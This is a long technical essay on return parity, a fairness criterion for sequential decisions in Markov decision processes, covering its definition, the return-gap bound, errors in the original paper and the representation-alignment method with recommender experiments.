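# Return parity in Markov decision processes: the work of Han Zhao and his coauthors

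## From fair single decisions to fair sequences of decisions, up to 2021

Return parity is a fairness criterion for systems that make repeated decisions about people. It requires that two demographic groups receive about the same total reward over time. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, which they first posted in November 2021. Han Zhao of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign is the last of the paper's six authors.

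The reward depends on the application. In a system that recommends films or jokes, it could be the user's satisfaction. For predictive policing, Chi and colleagues suggest the share of predicted crimes that officers at the scene observe. Return parity draws on the theory of repeated decisions and the study of fairness in single decisions.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated decisions. At each step a person is in some state, the system takes an action, a reward follows, and the person moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the present state and action. An MDP consists of states, actions, a starting distribution, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. A policy is a rule that gives the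 probability of each action in each state. A policy's return is its expected sum of discounted rewards.

Throughout, we use a small example adapted from Chi and colleagues. There are two states, good and bad. Each step in the good state gives a reward of 1, each step in the bad state gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Everyone stays in the state they start in, whatever the system does. Someone in the good state therefore has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and someone in the bad state has a return of 0. If everyone in group A starts in the good state and everyone in group B starts in the bad one, the return gap (the absolute difference between the two groups' returns) is 10 under every policy.

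Now suppose that actions can change a person's state. The system has two actions. In the bad state, "help" moves a person to the good state at the next step, while "wait" leaves them where they are. If a policy picks each action with probability one half, half of group B is still in the bad state after one step and a quarter after two. The state visitation distribution is the share of discounted time that a group spends in each state. The weights are 0.1 for the first step, 0.09 for the second, 0.081 for the third, and so on, and they sum to 1. Group B's share in the bad state is 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 + …), or about 0.18, which leaves 0.82 for the good state. The occupancy measure gives this share for each pair of state and action. It is about 0.09 for bad-and-help and 0.09 for bad-and-wait, and the good state's 0.82 is split between the two actions according to how often the policy picks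 each one there.

Return and occupancy measure are tied together by an identity:

return = (average reward under the occupancy measure) / (1 − γ)

For group B that gives 0.82/0.1, or about 8.2. The division by 1 − γ is needed because the discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on sum to 10, while the occupancy measure scales them to sum to 1. Two groups with the same rewards and the same occupancy measure must therefore have the same return, so one can try to reduce a return gap by bringing the groups' distributions closer together.

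### Integral probability metrics

That calls for a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. An integral probability metric starts from a chosen class of functions F and takes the largest difference that any of them shows between its averages under the two distributions P and Q:

d(P, Q) = the largest value of |average of f under P − average of f under Q|, over all f in F

Group A spends all its time in the good state, and the coin-flipping policy helps group B. If F contains every function whose values in the two states differ by at most 1, then the two groups' averages of any function in F differ by at most 0.18. The reward function reaches that limit, so the distance between the groups is 0.18. Dividing it by 1 − γ gives 1.8, the gap between their returns of 10 and 8.2. With the door locked, the distance is 1 and the return gap is 10.

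If F held only functions that differ by at most one half between the two states, the distance would drop to 0.09, but it would no longer be an upper bound on the gap, because the reward function would fall outside F. Chi and colleagues name two standard choices of F. The Wasserstein-1 distance uses all functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. If the two states lie one unit apart, these are the functions that differ by at most one between the states, which is the class used earlier. Maximum mean discrepancy uses functions of limited size in a space built from a kernel, a measure of how alike two points are. If the kernel assigns the two states zero similarity, the locked groups are about 1.41 apart, because the class then includes a function worth 0.71 in the good state and −0.71 in the bad one.

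### One-shot criteria and what they do later

Most of the fairness literature before 2021 dealt with one decision at a time. Demographic parity requires a system to select the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires it to select the same share of each group's members who would succeed, and the same share of those who would fail. Equal opportunity is a weaker form that keeps only the condition on those who would succeed. Accuracy parity requires the system's predictions to be equally accurate for both groups.

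Decisions also change people, and Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that a criterion meant to protect people can harm them as a result. In their lending simulation, a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default removes 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment breaks even when that chance is four fifths. If the bank maximises profit without a fairness constraint, it turns away some people whom a loan would have helped, but it makes no loan that lowers the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that maximising profit never lowers a group's average score if the repayment chance at which the bank breaks even is at least as high as the one at which a loan leaves the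 borrower's expected score unchanged.

Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. To do so, it must either refuse profitable customers in the better-off group or lend to people with lower scores in the disadvantaged group. The second option costs the bank less when the disadvantaged group is smaller. Past a certain lending rate, the score losses from defaults among the group's lowest-scoring borrowers outweigh the gains among its higher-scoring borrowers, and the group's average score falls.

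This happened in the simulation, which used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for white and black borrowers. With the loss-to-profit ratio at four, demographic parity lowered the average score of the black group, while equal opportunity gave nearly the same result as maximizing profit alone. With the ratio at ten, no criterion did harm, because a more cautious bank already sets a higher score threshold. Liu and colleagues also give conditions under which both criteria help, and others under which equal opportunity makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. A fairness criterion can therefore help or harm depending on the conditions, and telling which requires a model of how decisions affect people. Their own model is limited, since it covers a single step, relies on assumed score changes, and treats refusal as having no effect on applicants.

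Using the same kind of lending model, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) find a more hopeful case in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. They compare policies by how each performs on the population it has shaped, and a fairer policy can beat a less fair one on both the lender's loss and the fairness measure. When fairness means reducing the burden on the worst-off group, a high enough weight on fairness achieves this, provided that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them in a state where the lender's loss is lower than if it had rejected them. But improving both measures does not necessarily make applicants better off. If the lender's loss counts prediction errors, it can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy and therefore easier to classify.

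### Demographic parity over time

The closest predecessor of return parity is *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* by Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021). It appeared at AISTATS, the machine learning conference that published the return parity paper a year later, and a first version was posted in January 2019 as *Fairness with Dynamics*. Wen, Bastani and Topcu model the whole problem as an MDP and separate two kinds of reward. In lending, for instance, the decision-maker's reward could be the bank's profit, and the individual's reward could be 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The policy should maximize the decision-maker's reward while treating the groups alike in terms of the individual's reward.

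Wen and colleagues treat a person's group as a part of the state that never changes. For each group, they average the individual reward under the occupancy measure that the policy produces when people start in that group. The policy satisfies demographic parity with tolerance ε if the two averages differ by at most ε. Because they average rewards without dividing by 1 − γ, the locked example above has a gap of 1 on their scale, not 10. The definition reduces to the ordinary one-shot criterion if decisions never change anyone's state, and it becomes a version of equal opportunity if it counts only people who were qualified at the start.

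A policy cannot always achieve return parity, as a small counterexample in the 2019 version shows. The discount factor is 1/2. Members of the majority receive a reward of 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, whatever the policy does, so their discounted average reward is 1/2. Members of the minority also receive 0 at first. One action then sends them to a state where the reward is always 0, and the other to a state where it is always 2, so their average is 0 or 1. Neither action matches the majority's 1/2, but choosing between them with a fair coin does. The best fair policy may therefore have to randomise, whereas an MDP without a fairness constraint always has an optimal policy that involves no chance. If the reward of 2 is changed to 0, the minority receives nothing under any policy, and no fair policy exists.

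The coin toss also shows that a criterion on averages guarantees little to any one person. Half of the minority gets 1 and half gets 0, so the minority's average is 1/2 and the groups are equal, but no one in the minority gets 1/2.

Wen and colleagues show that a fair policy always exists if the individual's reward depends only on the action, as with a loan that counts the same for everybody. The proof is that a policy with the same action probabilities in every state must give both groups the same average reward. Such a policy is wasteful, though, because the bank ignores everything it knows about who will repay.

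The size of that waste shows up in their loan simulation. The state is the bank's current estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying, in effect a count of successes and a count of failures. A repaid loan adds one to the successes and a default adds one to the failures. A refusal adds to the failures too, on the reasoning that refused applicants may turn to more expensive credit, so refusal does damage here that it could not do in the 2018 model. Wen and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.1 and compared four policies:

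| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, no fairness constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Fair if states never changed | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Fair with changing states taken into account | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same odds for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

The argument depends on the second row, where a bank that imposes demographic parity as if its decisions had no consequences exceeds the tolerance. Correcting this costs the bank almost nothing. The effect is modest, and weaker still for equal opportunity (0.11 against 0.10). The figures also depend on several parameters chosen by hand, including the damage from a refusal, so they illustrate a mechanism but do not estimate its size in any real market.

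Wen and colleagues studied the long-term impact of policies in general MDPs almost three years before Chi and colleagues, who write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first work to do so. The framework of Wen and colleagues also covers return parity. If the individual's reward is the same as the decision-maker's, demographic parity for MDPs becomes return parity after rescaling by 1/(1 − γ). However, the 2019 work doesn't explain where a gap comes from. Its methods search for a fair policy, using linear programming when there are few states and repeated sampling otherwise.

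### The plan for taking a gap apart

That account is modelled on a paper about single predictions. *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studies regression, the prediction of a number such as a person's medical costs. Jianfeng Chi, Yuan Tian and Han Zhao worked on both this paper and the return parity paper. A group's error is the average squared difference between prediction and truth, and the error gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' errors. Accuracy parity means that the gap is zero.

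They first ask whether parity is possible. Predicting one constant for everybody achieves it if the true values have the same mean and the same mean square in both groups, but this is of little practical use. They therefore bound the gap by two terms. The first, which the data fix, is 8M² times the total variation distance between the groups' true values, where M is a limit on the size of all true and predicted values and total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event. The second, which training can change, is 3M times the difference between the two groups' average predictions for people with the same true value, averaged over true values.

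The split is sensible, but the theorem as printed is wrong. Suppose the true value is 0 for everyone. The model predicts 0 for all of group A, and for group B it predicts +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The true values have the same distribution in both groups and the average predictions agree, so both terms are zero. Yet the error is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. Squared error depends on the spread of the predictions as well as their average, but the second term compares only the averages. Comparing the full distributions of predictions at each true value easily fixes this and gives a bound of the same form. The corrected bound can still be loose. Once the total variation distance reaches one half, the first term alone is at least 4M², which no error can exceed, so the bound is uninformative.

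The flaw does not affect the method, which targets full distributions. One network turns each person's data into an internal representation, and a second network predicts the person's group from that representation and the true value. The first network is trained to predict the true value well while making the group hard for the second network to predict. At the ideal solution, the representation contains no information about the group beyond what the true value already provides. A second variant replaces the second network with a Wasserstein distance.

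Chi and colleagues tested both variants of the regression method on five datasets, with ten random seeds each. They report the best trade-offs between accuracy and error gap on four of them. On the fifth, law school records, closing the gap greatly reduced accuracy. The Wasserstein variant was more dependable than the guessing game, which trained unstably and on three datasets could fail to reduce the gap at all.

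Later in 2021, Chi, Tian and Zhao, with three new coauthors, followed the same steps in the same order for MDPs. They examined whether parity is possible, derived a bound that splits the gap into parts, developed a method that aligns representations to shrink the part that training can reduce, and tested it on data.

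## The definition of return parity and the bound on the return gap, 2021

Chi and colleagues give each demographic group an MDP of its own. The two MDPs share their states, actions and discount factor, but they may differ in starting distribution, transition probabilities and rewards. The same loan might, for example, lift members of one group into a better state more often than members of the other. Each group also has its own policy, although the two policies may coincide. Return parity with tolerance ε holds if

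|return of group A under its policy − return of group B under its policy| ≤ ε

A system could meet this condition by serving both groups equally badly, so the definition comes with an objective. If λ is group A's share of the population, the two policies should maximise

λ × (return of A) + (1 − λ) × (return of B)

among all pairs of policies that satisfy the condition. When group A makes up nine tenths of the population, a gain of 1 for A counts as much as a gain of 9 for B.

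Chi and colleagues mainly study two groups over an infinite horizon with discounted rewards, but they note that the theory extends to more groups and to a fixed number of steps without discounting. With a single step and a reward for each correct classification, return parity becomes accuracy parity.

### What was new

Chi and colleagues claim to be the first to work with general MDPs. They also write that, as far as they know, nobody had studied the return gap in MDPs before, although Wen and colleagues' demographic parity includes it as a special case.

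Transitions and rewards that depend on the group are not quite new either. Wen and colleagues treat the group as part of the state, so their framework already allows this dependence, and their 2019 counterexample uses it. Their exact algorithm assumes that an action moves members of both groups in the same way. But the proof in the 2019 version requires only that nobody changes group, so the algorithm also works when the transitions differ.

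Writing the groups as two separate MDPs makes the differences between them explicit, so one can ask how much each difference could contribute to a gap. The resulting decomposition and the deep-learning method built on it are both new. Chi and colleagues object that the algorithms of Wen and colleagues rely on linear programming or evolutionary search and do not scale to complex tasks the way deep reinforcement learning does.

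### When parity is out of reach

Proposition 3.1 states that for any number c there are two MDPs whose return gap is at least c under every pair of policies. The proof uses the locked example from the previous section, with a reward of c × (1 − γ) in the good state. For γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the reward is 1 and the returns are again 10 and 0, so no policy can satisfy return parity with a tolerance below 10.

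The gap in the proposition can be arbitrarily large because the rewards can be. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so the locked example is the worst case. With γ = 0.99, the same two groups' returns would differ by 100. Whether a tolerance of 1 is strict therefore depends on the discount factor and the scale of the rewards.

### The claimed sufficient condition

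Proposition 3.2 is meant to identify cases in which the best policies for the two groups also satisfy return parity. It uses a non-negative weight for every pair of state and action in each group, and two further non-negative numbers, b_A and b_B, which act as prices on the parity constraint. For each state, take the group's weight on that state and subtract γ times the weight that flows into it from all states. Call the result the net weight. The condition is that, for all non-negative values of these variables, some state satisfies three inequalities:

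- group A's net weight > (b_A − b_B) × A's chance of starting in that state
- group B's net weight > (b_B − b_A) × B's chance of starting in that state
- the sum of all weights times their rewards ≤ (b_A + b_B) × ε

When every variable is zero, the inequality for group A becomes 0 > 0, which is false in every state. The condition must hold for all non-negative values, including zero, so no pair of MDPs satisfies it and the proposition is vacuously true.

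The proposition is false under a more generous reading, which requires only that some set of values satisfies the inequalities. In the locked example, one such set gives each group a weight of 1 on the bad state and makes everything else zero. Each group's net weight there is 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, and the bad state has zero reward, so the inequalities become 0.1 > 0, 0.1 > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. All of them hold, but the return gap is 10.

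The first error is in the proof's use of Farkas' lemma, a standard result on when a set of linear inequalities has a solution. The lemma requires at least one of certain inequalities to fail in every case, but Chi and colleagues require all of them to fail. Replacing "and" with "or" fixes this step but reveals a deeper problem in the linear program to which they apply the lemma.

That program works with the values of states, where a state's value is the return of someone who starts there. A standard way to find the best attainable values is to assign each state a number, require that number to be at least each action's reward plus γ times the average number at the next state, and minimize the numbers at the starting states. Chi and colleagues do this for both groups at once and add the constraint that the groups' average starting values differ by at most ε.

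With that constraint, the numbers no longer have to be the values of any policy. Adding a constant k to all of group B's numbers raises the left side of each of B's inequalities by k and the right side by only 0.9k, so every inequality still holds. One can therefore raise the worse-off group's numbers until the two groups match.

In the locked example, group A's number for the good state must satisfy v ≥ 1 + 0.9v, so it is at least 10. Group B's number for the bad state must satisfy v ≥ 0.9v, which 10 satisfies. With ε = 0, the program's solution assigns 10 to both groups, so the gap is zero, although group B receives no reward under any policy. The repaired condition is true for every pair of MDPs, because it only requires this program to have a solution. If it implied the proposition's conclusion, parity would always hold, which contradicts Proposition 3.1.

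In the 2019 version of their paper, which Chi and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues warned against adding a parity constraint to the value program because the program might then have no solution. With return parity it always has a solution, but that solution may not describe any policy. The problem is confined to Proposition 3.2, because nothing later in the return parity paper depends on it. A much simpler test for the same purpose is to find each group's best return separately and check whether the two differ by at most ε.

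### A linear program that works

A sound program chooses occupancy measures and places the parity constraint on the returns that follow from them. Let x(s, a) be group A's occupancy measure for action a in state s, and y(s, a) group B's. With r_A and r_B for the groups' rewards, the program is to maximise

[λ × Σ x(s, a) r_A(s, a) + (1 − λ) × Σ y(s, a) r_B(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

over all non-negative x and y, subject to

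|Σ x(s, a) r_A(s, a) − Σ y(s, a) r_B(s, a)| / (1 − γ) ≤ ε

and to a balance equation for each group and each state:

share of time in the state = (1 − γ) × chance of starting there + γ × share of time flowing in

The inflow to a state is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the group's share for that pair times the chance that the pair leads to that state. Everything is linear in x and y, because the absolute value can be written as two linear inequalities.

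The balance equations prevent the error described above. Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies them. Conversely, any x that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, found by dividing x(s, a) by the total share of state s. In a state the group never visits, the policy can choose any action. Wen and colleagues prove both directions for their own program. The converse holds because the balance equations have only one solution once the policy is fixed. In the locked example, the equations keep each group in the state where it started, so the program correctly has no solution for any tolerance below 10.

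The program also determines exactly when parity is possible, which Proposition 3.2 was meant to help with. Any weighted average of two solutions to a group's balance equations is also a solution, so each group can attain every return between its lowest and its highest. Parity is therefore possible with separate policies if and only if the two groups' ranges overlap or come within ε of each other.

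The objective can also lower one group's return without raising the other's. Suppose that everyone starts in the bad state, and that "help" moves members of group A to the good state at the next step but does nothing for group B. Group A can have any return from 0 to 9, while group B always has 0. With a tolerance of 1, the best solution gives A a return of 1, which is 8 less than its maximum, and leaves B at 0. A policy achieves this by helping each member of A still in the bad state with a probability of 1/81 at each step.

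Without the constraint, each group's own policy maximises that group's return, so the constraint cannot raise either group's return, and the solution does not depend on λ as long as both groups have some weight. A constraint can raise the worse-off group's return when both groups must share a policy, or when the decision-maker maximises something other than the reward to be equalised. But with a shared policy the program is no longer linear, because x and y must imply the same action probabilities in every state.

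Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the sound formulation in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They credit Chi and colleagues with defining return parity, give each group its own policy and transitions, and constrain the returns themselves. For a single task, their problem is the one above with equal weights and the same rewards for both groups.

### The bound on the return gap

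A linear program needs a variable for every pair of state and action, which is impractical for a system with thousands of items to recommend. Chi and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound on the gap that can guide the training of a neural network. Their Theorem 3.1 follows from changing one ingredient at a time. Consider four average rewards, where "states" means a group's state visitation distribution:

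1. A's rewards, A's policy, A's states
2. B's rewards, A's policy, A's states
3. B's rewards, B's policy, A's states
4. B's rewards, B's policy, B's states

The top and bottom lines are the returns of groups A and B, respectively, each multiplied by 1 − γ. They differ by at most the sum of the three steps.

Only the rewards change from line 1 to line 2, so the average changes by at most the largest difference between the groups' rewards for any state-action pair.

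Only the policy changes from line 2 to line 3. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, the average reward in each state changes by at most R times the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in that state. The policy difference is the average of this sum over A's states.

The last step changes only the states. Both lines now average the same function, the mean reward that group B's policy earns in each state with B's rewards. If the class F behind an integral probability metric contains that function, the two averages differ by at most the distance between the two state visitation distributions. Dividing everything by 1 − γ gives the theorem:

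return gap ≤ (reward difference + R × policy difference + visitation distance) / (1 − γ)

Swapping the groups throughout gives the same bound, but with the policy difference averaged over B's states. The bound therefore holds with the smaller of the two averages, provided F contains the mean reward function of each group.

The proof is correct. The following cases, all with γ = 0.9, isolate the three terms. The distance uses every function whose values differ by at most 1 between states.

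| What differs | Example | Returns | Gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Everyone is always in the good state, which pays 1 to A and 0.8 to B | 10 and 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Policies | There is one state, and the action that pays 1 (the other pays 0) has probability 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B | 9 and 6 | 3 | 6 |
| State visitation | A spends 0.7 of discounted time in the good state and B spends 0.5; it pays 1 and the bad state 0 | 7 and 5 | 2 | 2 |

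The policy term is twice as large as necessary in this example because it allows for rewards between −R and R. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, half the term is enough.

Bounds of this form had appeared in Han Zhao's earlier work. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed that when a classifier is trained on one population and used on another, its error on the new population exceeds its error on the old one by at most the sum of two terms. The first is a distance between the two input distributions. The second is the difference between the two correct labellings, averaged over whichever population gives the smaller figure. The regression bound of Chi and colleagues also takes the smaller of two such averages. Theorem 3.1 does not share the flaw in that bound, because a return is itself an average of rewards, so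 comparing averages is enough.

### A missing factor

If both groups have the same rewards and the same policy, only the visitation distance remains in the bound. Chi and colleagues write that the return gap is at most that distance, but they leave out the division by 1 − γ. The state visitation example shows that this can't be right. For two states and the class of functions used in the table, the distance is the difference in time spent in the good state, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, but the return gap is 7 − 5 = 2. Dividing the distance by 1 − γ gives a bound of 0.2/0.1 = 2, equal to the return gap.

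The slip doesn't matter when the distance is zero, because the gap is then zero with or without the factor. Perfectly aligned visitation therefore still guarantees equal returns. When the alignment is imperfect, the factor does matter, and guaranteeing a gap of at most ε requires a distance of at most (1 − γ) × ε. If ε is 1, the distance can be at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9, and 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

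### A bound in one direction

A small visitation distance guarantees a small return gap, but the gap can also be small when the distance is large. If both states in the locked example give a reward of 1, the visitation distance is still 1, the largest possible, and the bound is 10. Yet both groups have a return of 10, so the gap is 0.

How loose the bound is depends on F. If F contained only the reward function shared by the two groups, the bound would be exact but would only restate the gap. A richer class covers more possible reward functions, but the bound then includes differences between the groups that don't affect their actual rewards.

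The terms can also cancel. Suppose group A spends 0.7 of its time in the good state and group B only 0.5, but the good state gives a reward of 1 to A and 1.4 to B. Both returns are 7. The reward difference is 0.4, and the visitation distance is 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 if F contains every function that differs by at most 1.4 between the states. The bound is therefore 6.8, even though the actual gap is 0. The decomposition identifies possible sources of a gap, but not how much of an observed gap comes from each.

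Minimising the visitation distance is sufficient for minimising the return gap only if the distance can reach zero, although Chi and colleagues describe it simply as sufficient. For example, a recommender might have two possible policies. Under the first, group A watches only comedies, group B watches only thrillers, and everybody enjoys everything, which gives a distance of 1 and no gap. Under the second, the groups spend 0.7 and 0.5 of their time on films they enjoy and the rest on films they don't, which gives a distance of 0.2 and a gap of 2. Minimising the distance therefore selects the second policy, which has the larger gap and lower returns for both groups.

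Reducing one term may also enlarge another. Zhao and colleagues illustrated this for classifiers with a counterexample in their 2019 paper. One population lies between −1 and 0 on a line and the other between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere, so a single rule classifies both populations perfectly. Shifting both populations onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions coincide, but points above 1/2 then have label 1 in one population and 0 in the other, and points below 1/2 have the opposite labels. For any classifier that uses only the shifted points, the error rates on the two populations add up to 1.

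### The version with occupancy measures

Theorem C.1, in the appendix to the return parity paper, combines the policy and visitation terms into a single distance between occupancy measures:

return gap ≤ (reward difference + distance between occupancy measures) / (1 − γ)

The proof stops after the change of rewards. The remaining term is the difference between the averages of the same reward function under two occupancy measures, and the distance between the measures limits this difference if F contains the reward function. In the policy example from the table, the occupancy measures are 0.3 apart. The bound is 3, which equals the gap, while the bound from Theorem 3.1 is 6. The simplified form for equal rewards again lacks the factor 1/(1 − γ).

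This version is tighter in that example, but Chi and colleagues base their main method on Theorem 3.1. Under that theorem, they can train one shared policy, which removes the policy term and leaves only the visitation distance to reduce.

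## The method for aligning representations and its test on recommender data, 2021

Chi and colleagues built their main method on the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard technique for learning a policy by trial and error. A Q-network takes a state and estimates, for each action, the discounted sum of rewards that would follow if the system took that action now and the best actions afterwards. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate. The two groups share one Q-network, but each has its own feature extractor, a neural network that turns a raw state into the representation that the Q-network receives. The method brings the distributions of the two groups' representations closer together to reduce the visitation distance in Theorem 3.1.

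### Algorithm 1

Each iteration has three stages:

1. The system acts on users from both groups and stores every state, action, reward and next state in a separate buffer for each group. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes a random one, and the chance of a random action falls from 1 to 0.1 during training.
2. The algorithm draws stored steps from both buffers and trains the Q-network and both extractors to predict return.
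3. The algorithm adjusts an extractor to bring the two groups' representations closer, and leaves the Q-network as it is.

In the second stage, the target for each estimate is the reward plus γ times the estimate for the best action in the next state. The loss is the average squared difference between estimate and target. For someone in the good state of the locked example, an estimate of 10 is right, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the method uses the current network to choose the next action and a delayed copy of that network to estimate the action's value. But with the printed formula and setting, the copy takes 99% of its weights from the current network at every update, so it hardly lags. Either the formula or the setting is probably a misprint.

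The balance between prediction and alignment depends on how often the algorithm runs each stage, and Chi and colleagues vary this ratio in their experiments.

An alignment step changes only the extractor of the group that currently has the higher return. Chi and colleagues do this to keep training stable and to reduce harm to the group with the lower return. This protects the lower-return group only partly, because the next prediction stage retrains the shared Q-network on the changed representations, which can alter that group's recommendations too. Any direct harm from alignment falls on the better-off group, so one could object that the method reaches parity by levelling down.

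### Estimating the distance

The algorithm can use either of two integral probability metrics. For the Wasserstein-1 distance, it trains a third network, the critic, which assigns a number to each representation. It trains the critic to maximize the difference between the critic's average outputs for the two groups, and uses this difference as the estimated distance. It then updates the extractor to reduce that difference.

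Without a limit on its slope, the critic could make the difference arbitrarily large by scaling up its outputs. The Wasserstein-1 distance allows a slope of at most 1, so the algorithm adds a gradient penalty with a weight of 10. It picks random points on lines between the two groups' representations and penalises the critic when its slope there differs from 1. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the slope stays within the limit, so the estimate of the distance is approximate.

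Maximum mean discrepancy needs no critic. The algorithm computes it directly from samples with a kernel:

distance² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the kernel gives the two states in the locked example zero similarity, the squared distance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the distance is 1.41, as found earlier. Chi and colleagues combine eight kernels whose similarity falls off at different rates, because nobody knows how to choose the best one.

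Both estimates need samples from the state visitation distributions, and Algorithm 1 does not specify how to draw them. Samples from the buffers, the obvious source, could include states visited under earlier policies. Uniform draws would also weight late and early steps equally, whereas the theorem discounts late steps.

Algorithm 2, in the appendix, follows the version of the theorem with occupancy measures. Each group has its own policy, Q-function and extractor. The policy proposes a point in a continuous space of items, and the system chooses among the real items near it. The results were broadly similar, but training was less stable and took more computation because there were two policies to learn. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale Interactive Recommendation with Tree-structured Policy Gradient*, had already pointed out that with this kind of policy the proposed point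 and the recommended item can differ, so training may push the policy in the wrong direction. Xinyi Dai and Weinan Zhang worked on both papers.

### A likely source of the technique

Much of the design appeared a year earlier in a paper on another problem, *Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation* (2020). In it, Shen, Zhao and colleagues train an agent partly on data generated by a learned model of its environment. The generated data differ from the real data, and the model's errors build up over several steps. They therefore use separate feature extractors for real and generated data, and alternate between training the model and aligning the two sets of features. For the alignment, they use a Wasserstein critic with a gradient penalty of weight 10, and they offer a variant that uses maximum mean discrepancy.

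Jian Shen, Han Zhao and Weinan Zhang co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the return parity paper, so the technique very probably came from the earlier work, although the return parity paper does not cite it. The 2021 paper was new in applying the technique to two demographic groups and in adjusting only the better-off group's extractor.

In the 2020 paper, Shen and colleagues used alignment to raise return, and it did so on all six simulated control tasks, compared with the same method without alignment. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, adding alignment steps improved performance up to a point and then reduced it. They conclude that representations must be similar across the two kinds of data and still carry the information needed for prediction.

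### Aligned features and aligned visits

Theorem 3.1 concerns the distance between visits to real states, but the algorithm measures a distance between representations, which can be small even when the distance between visits is large. If the extractors map both states of the locked example to the same representation, the measured distance is 0, but the returns are still 10 and 0.

This does not contradict the theorem. If the representations are treated as the states, the policies and visits are identical, but the same state gives a reward of 1 to group A and 0 to group B. Dividing this reward difference of 1 by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives a bound of 10, which equals the gap. Chi and colleagues drop the reward term because they assume that the groups have about the same rewards, but that assumption may fail for representations even if it holds for raw states.

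The step from theorem to method also requires that a single function in F, the class of functions that defines the distance, give the average reward in a state from its representation alone, whichever group the person belongs to. The return gap is then at most the distance between representations divided by 1 − γ. Algorithm 1 does not enforce this condition. Bisimulation metrics, which compare states by their rewards and transitions, are one way to approach it.

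Zhao and colleagues had given a counterexample of the same form in their 2019 paper on domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one population must work on another. A function that maps every input to the same point aligns any two populations perfectly but makes accurate classification impossible. They also raised the natural objection that training would avoid such a function, because it would produce large errors on the training population too. This objection does not apply to their counterexample with two shifted intervals, where a classifier can be perfect on the training population and wrong everywhere on the other.

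The reply is stronger for return parity. In domain adaptation the second population has no labels, whereas Algorithm 1 observes the rewards of both groups, so a bad representation of either one should raise the prediction loss. Indeed, if the representations have the same distribution in both groups, the shared network's average prediction must be the same for both. With true returns of 10 and 0, the average errors in the two groups then add up to at least 10. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers:

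sum of the two error rates ≥ ½ × (distance between label distributions − distance between representations)²

This holds whenever the labels are at least as far apart as the representations. If one population always has label 1 and the other always has label 0, the label distance is 1, so with perfect alignment the two error rates add up to at least one half. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) later concluded that methods which align representations are "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

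The prediction loss therefore discourages giving the two states the same representation, but less strongly than these errors suggest. If the states share a representation and the groups supply equal numbers of samples, the Q-network settles on an estimate of 5 for everyone, which is wrong by 5 in each group. But the loss compares this estimate with targets computed partly from the network's own estimates, which are 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 for group A and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for group B. The squared error in training is therefore only 0.25, compared with 25 when the estimate is measured against the actual returns.

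The extractors can also shrink the distance without increasing the prediction loss. Suppose they represent the good state by 1 and the bad state by 0, so that the Wasserstein distance is 1. If group A's extractor now represents the good state by 0.01, the distance drops to 0.01. The Q-network can undo the change by multiplying its input by 100, which leaves every prediction, action and return as before. The bound no longer applies, because the reward now rises by 1 over an interval of 0.01, which is too steep for the Wasserstein class. The published settings include a penalty on large weights in the Q-network, but at one millionth it would hardly prevent this.

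Another difficulty is that the separate extractors require the system to know each user's group. Two users with identical histories can receive different recommendations because one is a man and the other a woman. Although the groups share a Q-network, their policies may differ on raw states, so the policy term that a shared policy was meant to remove from Theorem 3.1 can return. Shen and colleagues chose separate extractors for their flexibility, but Zhao and colleagues show that their lower bound on the errors also holds with separate extractors.

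### The simulated recommender

Chi and colleagues tested the method in three settings. Two used GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003), which contains 1 million ratings of about 4,000 films by about 6,000 users. They divided the users by gender in one setting and at age 45 in the other. The third used Book-Crossing, which contains more than a million ratings from a book-sharing site, and they divided its users at age 35. They removed films with fewer than 64 ratings, books with fewer than 32, and Book-Crossing users with fewer than 16 ratings.

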